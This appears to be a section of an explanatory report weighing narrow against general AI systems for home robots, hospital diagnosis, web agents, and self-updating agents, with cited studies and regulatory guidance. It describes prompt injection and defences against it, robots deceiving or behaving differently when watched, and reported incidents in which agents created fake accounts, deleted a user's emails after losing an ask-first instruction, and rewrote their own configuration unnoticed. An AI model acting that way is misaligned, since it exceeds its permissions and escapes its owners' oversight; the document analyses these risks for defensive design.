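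A contextual hazard depends on the situation as well as on the robot's movements. A robot can safely hand a whole blueberry to an adult but not to a one-year-old, and a harmless blanket becomes dangerous if the robot leaves it on a heater. Nobody can list every such case, which is a strong reason to want a robot with broad knowledge.

Misalignment means the robot acts against people's values even though its user means well. It might crush a bag of crisps while picking it up, or sweep rubbish under the rug so the floor looks clean. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues also count power-seeking and deception as misalignment, since a robot could gather physical resources or behave differently when people are watching. Adversarial actors are people who misuse the robot or attack it, for instance by editing a warning sign out of its camera images, and they can do more with a robot that has more skills.

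Most of the other conditions also count against a general robot. Burns and poisoning can cause permanent harm. Stopping isn't a safe fallback if the robot has just put a pan of oil on the stove, and there is usually no trained supervisor in the house. A robot that asks for help whenever it's unsure could overwhelm whoever has to answer.

A Simplex monitor could limit the robot's speed and force, but it couldn't recognise a blueberry. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues suggest that such robots may need "safety generalists", which are software monitors with knowledge as broad as the robot's own. Part of the safety case would then depend on a second general model that nobody can fully verify.

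For a single chore, a narrow robot with little reach avoids most of these problems. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need any knowledge of choking hazards, because it can't hand a baby a blueberry. Its designers still have to consider everything it can affect, since a camera can extend its reach to the internet. In 2020, a Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet, and screenshots ended up on Facebook.

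For many chores, the best choice is probably a general model in a physically weak robot. Soft materials and low-powered motors limit the damage from any mistake, including those that no guardrail detects. The owner could also keep the robot away from the stove, the medicine cabinet and the payment card, at least until it has a long record of safe work with less dangerous things.

### Hospital diagnosis

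Hospitals have advantages that homes lack. Software that only interprets scans can do little directly, a doctor usually has time to check its report before anyone acts on it, and the software can refer difficult cases to a specialist. Either a narrow or a general system could therefore be acceptable, so the choice depends more on which makes fewer mistakes.

Evidence from medical imaging is mixed. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) reports that Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies, beat the leading general models at locating, describing and diagnosing abnormalities. But *Super-Generalist* (2026) notes that specialist models often transfer poorly to other diseases and parts of the body. Specialist models may also invent more findings. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) found that general models gave answers free of invented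 findings in a median of 76.6% of tests, compared with 51.3% for medical models, although the two groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

General models have their own weaknesses. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven of them on 32 real cases and found that they sometimes relied on a misleading patient history over a scan that showed the truth. The researchers chose cases known to defeat simple pattern-matching, so the study is better evidence of how general models fail than of how often. They didn't test specialist models.

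A hospital might try to combine the strengths of narrow and general systems by giving a general model one narrow job, but the model may then fail to report dangers outside that job. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested four models on 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and something immediately dangerous, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the danger in only 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%.

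GPT-4o is outdated, and the cases were artificial. People also make similar mistakes. In an earlier experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. Still, the result shows a drawback of narrow use. GPT-4o could recognise the collapsed lung but left it out, whereas a nodule detector would miss it because it can't identify one.

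In Shin's experiment, a second model with no narrow task caught every omitted finding in 24 cases. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* proposes a compatible arrangement, in which specialist models for each organ report to a broader clinical system. For diagnosis, combining a specialist model, a general model and a doctor looks better than using any of them alone, provided the general model examines the scan itself instead of just summarising the specialist's report.

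These conditions change if the software starts to treat patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. Under its approach, the FDA would judge a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank as lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the same model did both. The discussion paper isn't binding, but it emphasises consequences and autonomy rather than breadth. It also suggests testing whether an agent stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

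### Software agents on the internet

An agent with a browser and an email account works under nearly the worst conditions in the table. It can't unsend an email, it acts faster than its owner can read, and anyone who publishes a web page can try to give it instructions. These conditions favour a narrow system, but nobody can list what the agent will encounter, which favours a general one. A narrow system also couldn't do the job, because tasks like comparing hotels on 20 unfamiliar websites require a broad understanding of language.

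Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection while both they and their defences rely on current language models. Asking the owner to approve every step isn't a good solution either, since a tired person will approve unsafe ones. The researchers recommend deciding what the agent may do before it reads anything untrustworthy.

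Suppose you ask an agent to email today's schedule to your boss. It first commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to your boss's address. An attacker who hides instructions in a calendar invitation might still change what the email says, but can't add a second email or change the recipient.

Developers can go further by using two models, one with access to tools and one that reads untrusted text but can't act. To find invoices among your files, for example, the first model could have a separate copy of the second read each file and answer only yes or no. At worst, a malicious file could then be wrongly counted as an invoice.

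These designs make the agent less adaptable. If the calendar shows that your boss has left the company, an agent with a fixed plan will send the email anyway. But the designs also prevent what the agent reads from changing what it does, and for bank transfers that protection is probably worth the lost adaptability.

Restricting permissions also guards against an agent's own bad decisions. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts, which it couldn't have done if its permissions had let it download approved tools but not post anything.

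### When approval expires

All these judgements assume that the system has not changed since people assessed it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, examine what happens when a system continues to change. They use "open-ended" as Hughes and colleagues define it, for systems that keep producing new behaviour, but they expect agents with long-term memory to have milder versions of the same problems.

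They define the risk of a future action A, as judged at time t, as

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(A) \mid M_t\big]$$

where h is the harm the action does and M_t is what the observer has learned about the system by then. A regulator might approve the system if this risk is below some threshold for the actions it expects. But an open-ended system will eventually do things that are harder to predict from what the regulator knew, and some of them may exceed the threshold. The approval was reasonable when the regulator gave it, but it no longer describes the system in use.

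If an agent updates itself every night and each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance of at least one such fault within a year is about 31%. Such an agent would also change too often to complete even the easiest test in the break-even table, which takes three days at a million tasks a day.

Sheth and colleagues describe two incidents with OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. In one, the agent was working through a user's inbox and had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, it condensed what it had stored and lost that instruction. It then began deleting emails, which required no new skills, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, the agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

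Unpredictable behaviour isn't necessarily harmful, however. AlphaGo kept surprising experts, but its moves affected only games of Go. Continued learning is much less worrying in a system that can't affect anything important, so the case for fresh approval is strongest when a system that keeps learning can also have important effects.

Regulators have begun to deal with software that changes in planned steps. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in August 2025, a manufacturer can describe future updates and how it will test them, then make those updates without a new application for each, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). This works if the manufacturer can predict and control the changes. But a hospital product built on another company's language model may change when that company updates the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled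 Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether such changes should need only internal records or its permission first.

Waymo's cars collect experience continuously, but in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo says it releases an improved driver only after a new safety assessment. Its recalls show that such an assessment can miss problems, but engineers at least know which version is on the road. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety all at once, and a developer that insists on testing every change gives up some speed.

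Wan and colleagues' idea of attaching the safety argument to the monitor is a partial solution, because a monitor can stay the same while the agent changes. But the agent must be unable to alter the monitor. OpenClaw could write to the file containing its instructions, so nothing in that file could reliably restrain it. A spending limit at the bank or a permission on someone else's server would have stayed in force however often the agent rewrote itself.
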